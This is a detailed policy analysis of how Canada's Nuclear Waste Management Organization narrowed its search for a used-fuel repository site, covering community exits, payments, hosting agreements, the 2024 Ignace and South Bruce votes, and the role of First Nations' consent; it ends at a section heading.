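The years of entry below come mainly from the NWMO's *Areas no longer being studied*. That page gives 2010 for Nipigon, but the consultants' report on the town, Golder Associates' *Initial Screening for Siting a Deep Geological Repository* (2012), dates its expression of interest to 9 November 2011. For Red Rock, Mitz and Schneider's *Initial Screening for Siting a Deep Geological Repository* gives 25 February 2011. Three of the communities are in Saskatchewan and the rest in Ontario.

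| Community | Entered | Left | Who ended it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Rock | February 2011 | June 2011 | NWMO | Geology |
| Ear Falls | 2010 | November 2013 | NWMO | Not among the areas with "strong potential" |
| English River First Nation (Sask.) | 2010 | November 2013 | NWMO | Same |
| Pinehouse (Sask.) | 2010 | November 2013 | NWMO | Same |
| Wawa | May 2011 | November 2013 | NWMO | Same |
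| Arran-Elderslie | 2012 | January 2014 | NWMO | Geology |
| Saugeen Shores | 2012 | January 2014 | NWMO | Geology and lack of space |
| Nipigon | November 2011 | June 2014 | Community | Council had enough information to decide |
| Brockton | 2012 | December 2014 | NWMO | Not among the areas with "strong potential" |
| Spanish | 2012 | January 2015 | NWMO | Same |
| The North Shore | 2012 | January 2015 | NWMO | Same |
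| Creighton (Sask.) | 2010 | March 2015 | NWMO | Geology |
| Schreiber | 2010 | March 2015 | NWMO | Geology |
| Central Huron | 2012 | 2017 | NWMO | Trouble sustaining local learning about the project |
| White River | 2012 | 2017 | NWMO | Same |
| Blind River | 2012 | December 2017 | NWMO | Geology, terrain and access, and weak prospects of partnership |
| Elliot Lake | 2012 | December 2017 | NWMO | Same |
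| Hornepayne | 2011 | November 2019 | NWMO | Search narrowed to two areas |
| Manitouwadge | 2011 | November 2019 | NWMO | Same |
| Huron-Kinloss | 2012 | January 2020 | NWMO | Land for a site available in South Bruce |
| South Bruce | 2012 | Still in the search in 2020 | | |
| Ignace | 2010 | Still in the search in 2020 | | |

Geology was the only stated reason for four of the 19 removals. For a fifth, Saugeen Shores, the NWMO cited both geology and a lack of space. The initial screening ruled out Red Rock because the area was unlikely to contain suitable rock (the NWMO's *Red Rock*). When the NWMO ended its work in Arran-Elderslie, it explained that there was too little of the preferred limestone at a depth of 500 metres.

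Creighton, a mining town on the Manitoba border, shows how a site that looked favourable in a desk study could fail in the field. *NWMO Creighton exit ends intense conversation*, in the local newspaper, The Reminder, describes a study area of two by ten kilometres, of which the repository would have needed about six square kilometres. Airborne surveys and mapping then revealed fractures. Building around them would have required a larger repository, and there wasn't room for one. Residents had argued over the proposal for four years, with protests and a petition, and the search there ended before they had to settle the argument. Nadine Smart, who campaigned against the proposal, felt "peace and relief", while the mayor, Bruce Fidler, was sorry to see it end. The Manitoulin Expositor reported that Schreiber's removal on the same day shocked its mayor.

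The NWMO gave vaguer reasons for dropping seven other communities. When the NWMO (2013) announced the results for the first eight to finish the desk studies, it named four with strong potential and said it had not selected the other four. It had judged all eight on safety, geology and fit with each community's long-term plans, but it did not say in the announcement which of these had counted against Wawa or Ear Falls. It announced the removal of Brockton, Spanish and The North Shore in much the same way.

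Social reasons became explicit in 2017. World Nuclear News' *Canada narrows repository site search* reported that studies in Central Huron and White River had ended. The NWMO's *Phase 2 Preliminary Assessments* (2017) attributes both decisions to "challenges in sustaining an active and inclusive learning program". In December, the NWMO dropped Elliot Lake and Blind River because the terrain was rugged and hard to reach, and because swarms of dykes, which are sheets of younger rock that cut through older rock, limited the room for a repository. Another reason was that several First Nations in the area were not taking part.

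Nipigon's council asked the NWMO for an interim report on its findings, read it, and resolved in June 2014 to leave the search, declaring that the township had "sufficient information to make an informed decision" (quoted in Northwatch's *Nipigon Withdraws from Nuclear Waste Burial Study*, 2014). TBnewswatch's *Nipigon withdraws from nuclear waste storage site selection process* reports that the mayor, Richard Harvey, still wanted information about the search to reach local people. The NWMO accepted the decision at once. Kathryn Shaver, an NWMO vice-president, called it "a clear demonstration of the process working as designed" (the NWMO's *Township of Nipigon Withdraws From Site Selection Process*, 2014). Six months later Brockton's mayor drew a similar conclusion from the NWMO's removal of his town, which suggests that almost any exit could be cited as proof that the process worked.

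The number of candidates fell from 22 to two mainly because the NWMO ruled communities out, not because communities declined the waste. The NWMO ended 19 candidacies, several of them to the disappointment of the council concerned, and only Nipigon withdrew. Nipigon's case shows that communities had a real power to leave and could use it without a dispute.

The count probably understates local resistance, though. If residents lost interest or turned hostile, the NWMO could drop the area before the council voted on leaving. This may have happened in Central Huron and White River, although the NWMO understood that both still supported studies in the wider area. The right to leave may also have influenced the NWMO without anyone using it, since it made little sense to drill for years in a community that was likely to leave.

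Nipigon's refusal also affected only Nipigon, and the studies in the other 14 communities carried on as before. When there are many candidates, a single refusal does little to set back the project, which helps explain why the NWMO could accept this one so graciously. The same refusal would have been a much larger setback in 2020, when only two areas were left.

### What the participation money bought

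The NWMO paid for studies and advice, and it also gave towns money for their own purposes. In November 2013, it promised $400,000 to each of the eight communities that had finished the desk studies. The money went into local "well-being" funds, which councils could spend on youth or seniors' programs, energy efficiency or economic development. Five communities in Bruce County, in southwestern Ontario, received the same offer in December 2014 (NWMO, *Huron-Kinloss and South Bruce will continue to more detailed study*, 2014), and the NWMO (2015) extended it to six more in northern Ontario the following month. The three rounds totalled $7.6 million for 19 communities. For Ignace, $400,000 was over $300 per resident.

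The NWMO offered further payments when it left an area. In July 2015, it offered $250,000 to each eligible community around Creighton and Schreiber (NWMO, 2015). In 2019, Hornepayne, Manitouwadge and nearby Constance Lake First Nation could each receive $700,000, according to the NWMO's notice on that round of payments.

Opponents thought the money was meant to buy goodwill. D'arcy Hande of Saskatoon argued this in a letter to The Reminder, pointing to the $400,000 grants and other sums he said the NWMO had spent in Pinehouse. The NWMO answered that the grants had no conditions and repaid communities for helping to advance a national project. Creighton kept its $400,000 after the NWMO dropped the town from the search, and a spokesman promised that the organization would honour its other financial commitments there.

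The payment record supports part of that answer. Of the first eight communities, the four that the NWMO dropped received as much as the four that it kept. None of the eight had agreed to host a repository or been asked to. Paying the dropped communities the same amount would have been an odd way to buy consent, because they could no longer give it.

But the payments could still encourage a community to stay. In November 2013 the NWMO announced that it would recognize other communities in the same way once they finished their desk studies, so every council still in that phase knew roughly how much finishing was worth. Nipigon withdrew seven months later, before finishing, and none of the three announcements of $400,000 grants includes it. The NWMO did offer the money to Arran-Elderslie and Saugeen Shores, whose studies had also stopped early, but it had ended those two candidacies itself,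 on interim findings. Nipigon may have received something in another way, but judging by the published lists, a town did better by waiting for the NWMO to drop it than by withdrawing. Paying the same amount to every community that left, whatever the reason, would have removed that incentive.

The grants were also small beside the project, which the NWMO was describing as an investment of $16 billion to $24 billion, with 600 to 800 workers a year on site during part of the construction. The Reminder presented the repository as a possible way out for a town that depended on one industry. For a community with few other prospects, that hope was probably a stronger inducement than a one-time grant. It is also harder to object to, because a host that takes on a burden for the whole country has a fair claim to benefit, which the 2010 rules recognized. The objection is stronger when it concerns the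 choice of towns, because a voluntary search that offers large local benefits will tend to attract places that badly need them.

The amounts paid don't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. That would take a comparison with similar towns that received no grants, or surveys from before and after, and the search produced neither. Until 2020 the payments could at most have bought continued participation, because no community had yet agreed to host the repository. The much larger sums in the hosting agreements came later.

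### How First Nations went from neighbours to partners

Under the 2010 rules, a First Nation could enter the search in the same way as a town, but only one of the 22 communities that entered was a First Nation, English River in Saskatchewan. The other First Nations became involved because a nearby municipality had volunteered.

The NWMO treated these nations as one of several kinds of "surrounding community". It encouraged the volunteering town to talk to them "as early as possible", and offered them funding from Step 3 onward. By Step 4, the NWMO itself would involve them in the regional study. It committed to respecting treaty rights and unresolved land claims, and to working with the Crown on the duty to consult. It also invited Indigenous people to contribute their knowledge of the land. But the rules gave the nations no decision of their own unless they volunteered to host the repository.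 A council of a few people could open a study on a nation's traditional territory, and the nation's role was to express its concerns.

This order of events was awkward in northern Ontario. Much of the land around the volunteering towns is Crown land subject to treaties, so a repository could affect the rights of people outside the town that had volunteered.

The NWMO changed its position gradually. By November 2013 it had announced that the project would go ahead only with the involvement of First Nations and Métis people as well as the volunteering community, "working together to implement it". In January 2015 it repeated this condition and spoke of partnership. The 2017 assessment went further, describing a "pivotal point" at which the search was moving from the towns that had started it to the wider partnerships needed to build the repository. Around Ignace, members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway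 Nation helped identify the preferred area for the first borehole.

Elliot Lake and Blind River are examples of how the change worked in practice. Both towns and two of their neighbours appeared supportive. Sagamok First Nation was learning about the project and helping to plan studies on its territory, and the NWMO limited its technical work to that territory. The other First Nations in the area had not joined in, and the NWMO saw little chance of a partnership with them. It gave this as a reason for ending the work, along with the difficult rock and terrain. The NWMO's *Blind River, Elliot Lake and Area No Longer Part of Site Selection* (2017) announced the decision on 6 December.

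Nations that had never volunteered could therefore help end a candidacy by declining to take part, though no rule had given them that power and they do not appear in the table of 22. Several First Nations around Hornepayne and Manitouwadge were also not taking part, but the NWMO kept studying those areas for two more years because others were involved and the rock looked better. "Involvement" and "partnership" are looser terms than consent, so the NWMO had to judge how many nations were enough and how much a missing one mattered.

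### The repository that Saugeen Ojibway Nation refused

The clearest Indigenous refusal of this period concerned a different repository. From the early 2000s, OPG planned to bury its low- and intermediate-level waste about 680 metres beneath the Bruce nuclear station on Lake Huron. This waste includes contaminated clothing, tools and used reactor parts, but no used fuel. The nearby Municipality of Kincardine signed a hosting agreement in 2004. In 2015 a federal review panel concluded that the project was unlikely to do significant environmental harm if OPG took the measures the panel recommended.

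The station stands on the traditional territory of Saugeen Ojibway Nation, made up of two First Nations, the Chippewas of Saugeen and the Chippewas of Nawash. In 2013, during the review, OPG promised not to build without the nation's support. On 31 January 2020, the nation's members rejected the repository by 1,058 votes to 170, or about 86 per cent against. OPG said it would respect the result and look for another solution, and later that year it withdrew the project from the federal assessment.

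No law required OPG to treat the vote as final. The refusal took effect mainly because OPG had already promised the nation that it would not start construction without the nation's support, so it could not plausibly respond to the vote by offering more consultation. The majority was also too large for anyone to dispute what the members wanted.

The timing also helped. OPG had spent years on studies and hearings but had not started digging, and the waste could stay in storage at the surface. The federal government had not approved the project either. Successive environment ministers had put off a decision after the panel reported, and in 2017 the minister asked OPG for more information about the effects on the nation's culture and rights. If OPG had broken its promise, it would have been asking the cabinet to approve the project despite an overwhelming Indigenous vote against it. It would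 also have had to keep running a waste facility on the territory of the people whose vote it had ignored.

The vote had a much larger effect than Nipigon's withdrawal, which only took one community off a list. OPG had no other site, so Saugeen Ojibway Nation's refusal ended the project, even though the host municipality supported it and a review panel had found it acceptable. OPG lost the plan it had worked on for more than 15 years, and the waste was left without a permanent destination.

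Saugeen Ojibway Nation's *Statement to Members* (2024) says decades of effort by its people are why the NWMO's search, too, came to require Indigenous consent. The 2010 rules did not require the consent of a nation in its position, which supports the claim that something had to force the change. It is harder to establish how much of the change was due to this nation, because the NWMO had begun to make Indigenous involvement a condition years before the 2020 vote and was dealing with many other First Nations at the time. The vote did at least show the NWMO what a refusal would look like in the nation's territory, where South Bruce was still a candidate and members had yet to decide about the used fuel.

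## The 2024 votes in Ignace and South Bruce, and the choice of site

In 2024 the two municipalities still in the search, Ignace and South Bruce, agreed to host the repository. Ignace's council agreed in July, after 77 per cent of voters in a poll supported staying in the search. South Bruce agreed after the yes side won an October referendum by 78 votes. Both councils had signed hosting agreements with the NWMO before their residents voted. On 28 November the NWMO chose the site near Ignace. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed earlier that month to enter the next phase, while Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the South Bruce site, had not yet decided.

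### A poll and a referendum

Ignace's council hired a consulting firm, With Chéla Inc., to determine residents' position on "continuing the process of being considered as a potential host community", according to the firm's *Ignace Willingness Study Final Report* (2024). Voters could take part online or at the local curling hall. The Fort Frances Times' *Nuclear vote near for Ignace residents* lists their options as having the township "continue participating" in the site search, having it "stop participating", or abstaining. As NWO Newswatch's *Ignace nuclear waste vote concludes* had outlined, the firm reported to a committee of nine residents, which then made a recommendation to the council. The council did not have to follow the firm's report or the committee's recommendation.

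South Bruce held a referendum under the Municipal Elections Act, Ontario's law for local elections. It asked whether voters favoured "declaring South Bruce to be a willing host" for the NWMO's repository, according to Bayshore Broadcasting. Under the Act, the result binds a council if at least half of eligible voters take part. With a lower turnout, the council could have decided for itself.

The Ignace figures below come from the Township of Ignace's (2024) press release announcing its decision. The South Bruce vote count comes from the American Nuclear Society's *South Bruce votes yes on hosting Canadian repository* (2024), and the size of the electorate comes from CTV News London's *South Bruce residents vote in favour of hosting nuclear waste project*.

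| | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 26 to 30 April 2024 | 28 October 2024 |
| Question | Continue or stop participating in the site search | Declare South Bruce a willing host, yes or no |
| Who could vote | Residents and property owners aged 16 and over | Municipal electors, who must be 18 and Canadian citizens |
| Eligible voters | About 1,035 | 4,525 |
| Turnout | About 62% | 69% |
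| In favour | 495 (77.3%) | 1,604 (51.2%) |
| Against | 133 (20.8%) | 1,526 (48.8%) |
| Abstained | 12 (1.9%) | Not an option |
| Binding on council | No | Yes |

The Ignace turnout is approximate because With Chéla estimated the number of eligible people. CTV News' *Northern Ont. community votes in favour hosting nuclear waste site* gives that number as 1,065, which would lower the turnout to 60 per cent. Ignace's council unanimously accepted the committee's recommendation on 10 July and declared the township a willing host at the same meeting. South Bruce's council formally received its binding referendum result on 12 November, according to the Municipality of South Bruce's *SB Council Formally Receives Referendum Results Declaring SB a Willing Host* (2024).

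The question on the Ignace ballot was milder than South Bruce's, but the answer had at least as strong an effect. A voter who chose "continue participating" could reasonably have understood it as agreement to one more step. Under the township's contract with the NWMO, however, a formal notice of willingness meant that Ignace "consents and agrees to host the Project". The July press release didn't make this clear either, since it described the township as having agreed to remain a potential host. Residents had been discussing the repository for 14 years, so most probably knew what was at stake, but South Bruce's question still matched the consequences of a yes more closely.

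South Bruce's question was clearer, but its vote was closer. If 40 people had switched from yes to no, no would have won, and the council would have had to report that the municipality was unwilling. CTV News London's *Some 'no' voters seek recount in 'tight' nuclear waste referendum* reports that some opponents wanted a recount. The mayor, Mark Goetz, had not expected such a close result and spoke of healing divisions, according to Global News' *Mayor didn’t expect tight result in Ontario community vote*.

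Under provincial law, a 51 per cent vote was enough to bind the council, but the law didn't oblige the NWMO to accept that result as the "compelling" willingness its 2010 rules required. The NWMO chose the other site, so it didn't have to decide whether 51 per cent met that standard.

### What the hosting agreements would pay

Ignace signed its hosting agreement on 18 March 2024, 39 days before its poll opened. South Bruce signed on 1 May, almost six months before its referendum. The Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement* provided for payments of $169,962,100 if the NWMO chose the Ignace area, and the Municipality of South Bruce's *Hosting Agreement* provided for an estimated $418,182,000 if it chose South Bruce. Both totals are in 2025 dollars, and the payments rise with inflation.

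| | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Total if chosen | $170 million | $418 million |
| Last scheduled payments | 2105 | 2162 |
| Due by the end of 2042, before any fuel arrives | About $73 million | About $156 million |
| Payment on leaving after a no | $5 million | $4 million |
| Payments after a yes, if the NWMO chose the other site | $8 million | $8 million |

South Bruce's total is larger partly because it includes taxes and payments in place of taxes. The repository would have been inside the municipality, so the NWMO agreed to pay $103.5 million in place of property tax on it. The total also includes about $9.9 million in estimated taxes on a visitor and research centre. Ignace could not have taxed the repository because the site was outside its boundaries. South Bruce also has more people, so the payments come to about $92,000 for each eligible voter there, compared with $164,000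 in Ignace, although the two electorates were defined differently.

South Bruce's payments would have continued through 70 years of monitoring after the last fuel went underground. Ignace's payments run from 2024 to 2105, according to Northern Ontario Business' *Ignace and nuclear waste organization ink historic agreement*. Under the agreement's schedule, the NWMO would finish placing fuel around 2105 and monitoring would end in 2174. The agreement lasts until monitoring ends, so Ignace would have obligations for about 70 years after its payments stopped.

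Annual operating payments make up $86.8 million of Ignace's total, or just over half. Another $30 million is for infrastructure and community well-being. The township also receives 50 cents for each fuel bundle placed in the repository, and lump sums when the project reaches certain milestones, such as $6 million when the regulator licenses construction.

The agreement also offered $10 million outside that total for housing, infrastructure, emergency services and similar needs. The township had to submit a written proposal and agree on it with the NWMO before receiving any of this money. The NWMO has since paid all $10 million in a lump sum, according to NetNewsLedger's *Ignace receives $10M from NWMO hosting agreement for infrastructure and future growth*.

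Each municipality would receive an exit payment even if it refused. Agreeing would bring Ignace an extra $3 million and South Bruce an extra $4 million, even if the repository went elsewhere. Ignace was also due $1.5 million for completing its decision process, whatever the answer, and another $500,000 if it finished by 30 June. The bonus rewarded speed, although residents were supposed to run the process at their own pace. The council made its decision ten days after the deadline.

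### What the municipalities promised in return

Both municipalities agreed to support the project if they voted yes. At the NWMO's request, they would write letters to regulators, speak at hearings and declare their support in public. Neither could argue that the NWMO should be refused an approval. Each could review and comment on drafts of the main applications before the regulators saw them, but the NWMO had the final say over changes. A municipality that missed the deadline for comments (45 days in Ignace and 30 in South Bruce) gave up its right to raise concerns about those documents with the regulators.

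Ignace's restrictions go further. The township may not support anyone else, "including any resident or other municipality", who opposes an approval in a regulatory process. If the NWMO rejects the township's comments on an application, the township may repeat them to the regulator but may not go to court over them. Even after the agreement ends, it may not make disparaging remarks about the project or the NWMO, or "any statement indicating that the Municipality does not support the Project".

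Read literally, Ignace's ban applied from the day the council signed the agreement, more than five weeks before residents started voting. South Bruce's duties of support began only once it had declared itself willing, but the paragraph containing Ignace's ban has no such condition. The agreement clearly allowed the council to say no, and a court might take that into account when interpreting the ban. Still, a council that had doubts in April 2024 would have had reason to keep quiet about them.

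Both agreements include some protections for the municipality. Ignace may still tell a government body what it reasonably believes to be true, including criticism of aspects of the project. Its council also keeps its discretion over permits inside the township, though this power matters less than usual because the repository would be outside it. These exceptions let Ignace criticize details of the project but not oppose it.

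The restrictions apply to the municipality as an institution, so private residents remain free to object. But if residents changed their minds, their council could not present their objection without breaching the contract. If the NWMO established a breach and the township didn't correct it, the NWMO could suspend payments and deduct its losses from them. A newly elected council would be bound by the same contract.

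### Changes to the project, and the end of the right to leave

Neither municipality obtained a veto over changes to the fuel. Ignace's agreement accepts fuel from Canada's existing reactors and from small modular reactors whose developers had already applied for a construction licence. These newer reactors are built largely in factories, and some use different fuel. If the NWMO wants to add fuel from later reactors, it must describe the change and let the township comment. It can then go ahead if regulators approve, and the township has agreed in advance to support the change.

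South Bruce negotiated a stronger process. Its agreement covered only fuel from existing reactors of the standard Canadian design and from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited's operations. The NWMO would have had to give three years' notice before applying to add a different kind of fuel, and help pay for local education about it. It would also have had to seek the municipality's support for any new source of fuel or fundamental change to the design. Without that support, it could still have proceeded, but South Bruce would not have had to speak in favour of the change. Both agreements rule out foreign waste and liquid waste.

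The NWMO's project summary promises Ignace a say over any fuel beyond 5.9 million bundles, but the township's contract doesn't give it one. The clauses that define the project identify fuel by its source and set no limit on the number of bundles. The payment schedule guarantees Ignace at least the 50-cent fees for 120,000 bundles a year over 62 years, or 7.44 million bundles. This minimum isn't a forecast of the fuel, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Ignace consented to only 5.9 million. The township's say over a larger repository therefore depends on the NWMO keeping a public promise, unless the parties have since changed the contract.

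In 2010 the NWMO had promised that a community could leave until it signed a final agreement. The agreements with Ignace and South Bruce let them leave even after signing, by giving formal notice that they were unwilling. This was an improvement, because they knew the terms while they were still free to refuse. But neither agreement allowed the municipality to withdraw once it had given notice that it was willing.

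The NWMO kept the right to abandon the site even after choosing it, in which case Ignace would receive at most $6.6 million to cover unfinished projects and other commitments. South Bruce had obtained more protection. The NWMO could have left only before placing any waste, it would have had to repair damage to the site, and the municipality could then have revoked its willingness. Ignace has no equivalent right to revoke its consent.

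### Signing the terms before the vote

Settling the terms first makes a vote more informed. Residents who don't know what they would get or owe can only approve the general idea of a repository. Ignace's mayor, Kim Baigrie, argued that the signed agreement gave the community a clear account of the economic and social terms it had to consider, according to World Nuclear News' *Canadian township signs potential repository hosting agreement*. A council also has more bargaining power before a vote, because residents may still refuse. South Bruce's council had decided years earlier to finish negotiating before it put the question to voters.

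But a signed agreement can also sway the vote. A no vote then means losing a specific sum, and the council has a stake in the result when residents might be relying on it for impartial advice. The Township of Ignace (2024) denied in a public statement that signing had settled or influenced the decision on willingness. On 22 April, four days before voting began, it issued another statement, *Your Voice, Your Choice!* (2024), which urged every resident to register a choice and to understand "the official position of this Council". By then, the council had unanimously approved the agreement.

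The South Bruce vote is some evidence that this pressure has limits. The council there had also signed its agreement before the vote, for a much larger total, and almost half of voters still said no. The two results can't show how much the agreements affected opinion, because the municipalities differed in too many other ways. South Bruce is a farming area where the NWMO had secured more than 1,500 acres within the municipality, while Ignace is a small northern town about 40 kilometres from the site it would host.

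The NWMO could have reduced the bias toward a yes vote without giving up the benefits of signing first. It could have paid the same amount for a yes as for a no until it chose a site. It could also have released the councils from any duty to support the project until residents had voted, as South Bruce's agreement already did.

### Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not decided

The South Bruce referendum alone could not make the site available, because the NWMO had said it would need approval from both the municipality and the local First Nation, according to Global News. In July, the NWMO's *Township of Ignace confirms it is a willing host community* called Ignace the first of four communities to share a decision. Saugeen Ojibway Nation, one of the other three, had rejected Ontario Power Generation's separate repository in 2020 and had still not voted on the NWMO's in late 2024. NWO Newswatch's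 *Wabigoon Lake gave an overwhelming yes, chief says* reported that the Nation planned to decide in 2025.

The NWMO intended to choose a site by the end of 2024. To choose South Bruce on that schedule, it would have had to break its commitment and act without the Nation's answer. The Nation had not refused, but in practice the lack of an answer ruled out South Bruce just as a refusal would have.

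The NWMO had set the deadline itself, and the hosting agreements allowed for a delay. If a municipality declared itself willing and the site decision came after December 2024, the NWMO would keep paying for the municipality's participation for up to four years after that declaration. The NWMO could therefore have waited for Saugeen Ojibway Nation until 2028 without breaching either contract. Waiting would have cost money and left the communities uncertain for longer. It would also have let the NWMO choose between the two areas after all the hosts had had time to answer.

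Because the Nation had not yet decided, a narrow no in South Bruce would have led to the same choice of site that year as its narrow yes did. Ignace's vote mattered far more, although its procedure was looser, because a no there would have left the NWMO without any area where both the municipality and the First Nation had agreed.

### The NWMO's reasons for choosing the Revell site

The NWMO said in *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada’s deep geological repository* (2024) that it chose the site mainly because it considered the site safe, based on its technical studies, and because both host communities had shown they were willing to continue. It also referred to reconciliation with Indigenous peoples and agreed to Wabigoon Lake's own approval process. The announcement did not call the South Bruce site unsafe, compare the two sites or explain how much weight each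 reason carried.

The published technical work suggests that either site could have passed the NWMO's safety test. The NWMO had drilled six deep boreholes at Revell and two at South Bruce, where it planned to build in limestone under thick layers of shale. In 2022 it published a *Confidence in Safety* report on each site, and each report concluded that a repository there could safely contain the fuel. The NWMO's reference design at the time covered the rock types at both sites.

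Revell's crystalline rock is strong and keeps tunnels stable, but water can move through its fractures, so the safety case depends on knowing where they are. The limestone and shale in southern Ontario lie in broad, even layers that are easier to predict from a few boreholes, and the shale lets very little water through. South Bruce is also near the Bruce nuclear station, which holds a large share of Canada's used fuel, so choosing Revell means moving that fuel much farther by road or rail.

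The most likely explanation is that the NWMO treated safety as a minimum standard, which both sites met, and chose between them based on willingness and the deadline. Only Revell, the northwestern site, had agreement from both its municipality and its First Nation by the end of November, and the NWMO announced its choice within weeks of Wabigoon Lake's vote. The NWMO may also have preferred Revell for technical reasons or because of its cost, but the announcement doesn't include the comparison an outsider would need to check this.

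A consent-based process could reasonably work this way. If two sites are both safe enough, choosing the one whose hosts have agreed respects their decision and gives up little safety. This argument depends on both sites being safe enough, and in November 2024 the evidence for that came from the NWMO. No federal regulator had yet reviewed an application for either site.

### Criticism of the Ignace poll

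Opponents argued that Ignace's council, more than its residents, made the decision. In NetNewsLedger's *We the Nuclear Free North Commentary*, the alliance of that name noted that the township had resolved in 2020 to make the decision itself and not to hold a referendum. It objected that the council had appointed the committee that reviewed the poll, and that the committee had received the consultant's report in private. The council voted minutes after hearing the committee's recommendation.

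The township had once planned more time for public discussion. *Ignace Township Update on Willingness* describes a process in the style of "deliberative democracy", in which residents would consider and discuss the options before answering. A local committee would then share the results, invite comments and allow time for reflection before the council decided. In July 2024, however, the council voted before the public could read the full consultant's report meant to inform the decision. After the vote, the township promised in a press release that the report would be available "over the next couple of hours".

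The committee's co-chair, Roger Dufault, defended the process as democratic and said members had spent weeks of their own time studying the findings. The poll was also open to 16- and 17-year-olds, whom a referendum would have excluded. Interviews by With Chéla could record reasons and doubts that a yes-or-no ballot would miss.

With full turnout, the no side would have won the poll only if more than nine in ten of the people who did not vote had chosen no. The criticisms therefore give little reason to think that most of Ignace opposed the project. They are stronger against the claim that residents made the decision, because the council controlled the question, the committee and the timing, and no law required the council to follow the result.

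### The neighbours without a vote

The Township of Ignace's *Ignace Willingness Decision Report* (2021) defined the community by the township's municipal boundaries. This is the usual rule for a local vote, and it suited South Bruce, where the proposed site was inside the municipality. The site near Ignace was some 40 kilometres from the township, and people who lived closer to it could not vote in the township's poll.

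Melgund, for example, lies along the highway between Ignace and Dryden and is closer to the site than Ignace is. It includes the small settlements of Dyment and Borups Corners. It is unincorporated, with a local services board but no municipal council, so its residents had no body that could volunteer or withdraw on their behalf. Dryden, a city of about 7,400 people on the other side of the site, does have a council. But the city had not entered the search, and its residents got no vote on hosting although they outnumber Ignace's by about six to one.

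One reply is that any boundary leaves someone out. If everyone within a certain distance could vote, the NWMO would have to justify the distance, and a large town at the edge could outvote the people nearest the site. Dryden could also have asked to join before the search closed to new communities in 2012. The NWMO says it worked with the neighbours of the volunteering communities throughout, and its rules offered nearby municipalities funding to take part. Anyone can submit comments to the federal review.

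These replies are a better argument for having some boundary than for this particular one. Ignace had a vote because it had volunteered. Dryden could have volunteered too, but Melgund could not. The neighbours received funding and a chance to comment, but they could not stop the process. First Nations outside the partnership raised a similar objection and had stronger legal rights to support it. Eagle Lake First Nation challenged its exclusion in court.

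The hosting agreement left Ignace's neighbours more isolated, because under it Ignace's council promised not to support people in Melgund or Dryden if they ask the federal reviewers to reject the repository.

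## What Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to, and the approval it kept for itself

In November 2024, members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted to let the repository project enter its next phase of study and review. The Nation will decide later whether to give final approval, through its own process under Anishinaabe law, and the NWMO says a contract commits it to accept the result. Ignace had given up its right to withdraw that July, which left the Nation as the only host that could still refuse. But the contract is confidential, and it is unclear whether federal law would back a refusal.

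### Twelve years of preparation

The Nation has about 1,100 members, whom it calls the Manomin People, after the wild rice they harvest. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) describes the land as alive and having spirit, and people's relationship with it as the foundation of Anishinaabe law and government. Anyone who harvests rice, fishes or builds on the land therefore owes it respect. The Nation and the NWMO say the repository site is in the Nation's territory, but Eagle Lake First Nation claims in a court application that the site is in its own territory.

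The Nation did not volunteer for the search. After Ignace entered it in 2010, the Nation's leaders decided to study the project themselves instead of relying on other people's accounts. In February 2014 they signed a protocol with the NWMO that allowed formal talks to begin, and the NWMO held an open house in the community that April. Several more agreements followed, including a "Learn More Agreement", the NWMO's name for a contract that helps a community study the project before it decides anything about hosting.

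Much of the preparation took place at gatherings on the reserve and in Thunder Bay, Winnipeg and Calgary, according to a chapter the Nation wrote for the NWMO's 2025 project description. Members discussed technical studies, spent time on the land, and heard from elders and young people. The leaders told members they could say no at any point if they believed the project was unsafe.

The gatherings also came to serve a purpose largely unrelated to nuclear waste. Some people who attended had grown up away from the community, including survivors of the Sixties Scoop, in which Canadian child-welfare agencies took Indigenous children from their families. Many took part in a ceremony for the first time. This probably involved people in the decision who would otherwise have had no part in it. It may also have created some goodwill toward the project, because an agreement with the NWMO had helped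 make the learning possible.

### The vote

The Nation held a referendum, open to all its members, that closed on 16 November 2024. Before the vote, its leaders held a session to explain the proposed hosting agreement to members. Of those who voted, 87.4 per cent were willing to go on to the regulatory phase.

The Nation has given the percentage of support but not the turnout. For several months it did not give the percentage either. Chief Clayton Wetelainen said only that support was higher than Ignace's 77 per cent, according to NWO Newswatch's *NWMO makes 'milestone payment' to First Nation*, published in March 2025. The exact figure appears in the project description filed in December 2025.

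Without the turnout figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the Nation supported going ahead. Yes voters were a majority of eligible voters only if turnout was above about 57 per cent. Requiring such a majority would be a demanding test, though, and neither municipality met it. Yes voters made up about 48 per cent of eligible voters in Ignace and 35 per cent in South Bruce.

The Nation answers to its members for how it votes and has no general duty to publish the details. But the NWMO relies on the vote as evidence that a national project has a willing host, so people outside the Nation have a reason to want to know the turnout and the ballot wording.

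### What the yes covered

Two days after the vote, the Nation said in a press release that members had voted on whether to "progress into a site characterization process", meaning detailed study of the site. According to the release, the result showed that the Nation was willing to enter environmental and technical assessments that would determine whether the site was safe and suitable, but it "does not signify approval of the project". The chief and council expected that the NWMO might need a decade to finish its plans and studies and obtain its permits.

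The NWMO announced the result the same day under a stronger headline, *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024). The text below it was closer to the Nation's account and referred to support for "moving forward to the next phase", but the NWMO left out the Nation's statement that the vote was not approval. It also mentioned that a federal review would follow, but not a review by the Nation. Nine days later, the trade publication ExchangeMonitor ran the headline *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation consents to storage of spent fuel in Canada* (2024), although the Nation had agreed only to further study.

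The NWMO chose the site on 28 November. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation welcomed the decision that day and called hosting Canada's used fuel "one of the most important responsibilities of our time". But it said the project could continue only with proof that it would be safe, respect the environment and protect Anishinaabe values. The Nation would decide this for itself, separately from the federal regulators. World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository* reported that the NWMO had already agreed to this process.

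By December 2025, the Nation had changed its wording slightly, writing in the project description that it "has agreed to host" the repository if the NWMO can build and operate it under those same conditions. This is still a conditional yes, but it may leave the Nation less room to refuse than its November 2024 position did. Having agreed to host on three conditions, the Nation may have to show that the project fails one of them, whereas a nation that has approved nothing can refuse for any reason, including a change of heart. The third condition, upholding Anishinaabe values, is broad enough to leave considerable room to refuse, especially if the Nation judges whether the project meets it. It is not public whether the contract leaves that judgment entirely to the Nation.

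### The Nation's Regulatory Assessment and Approval Process

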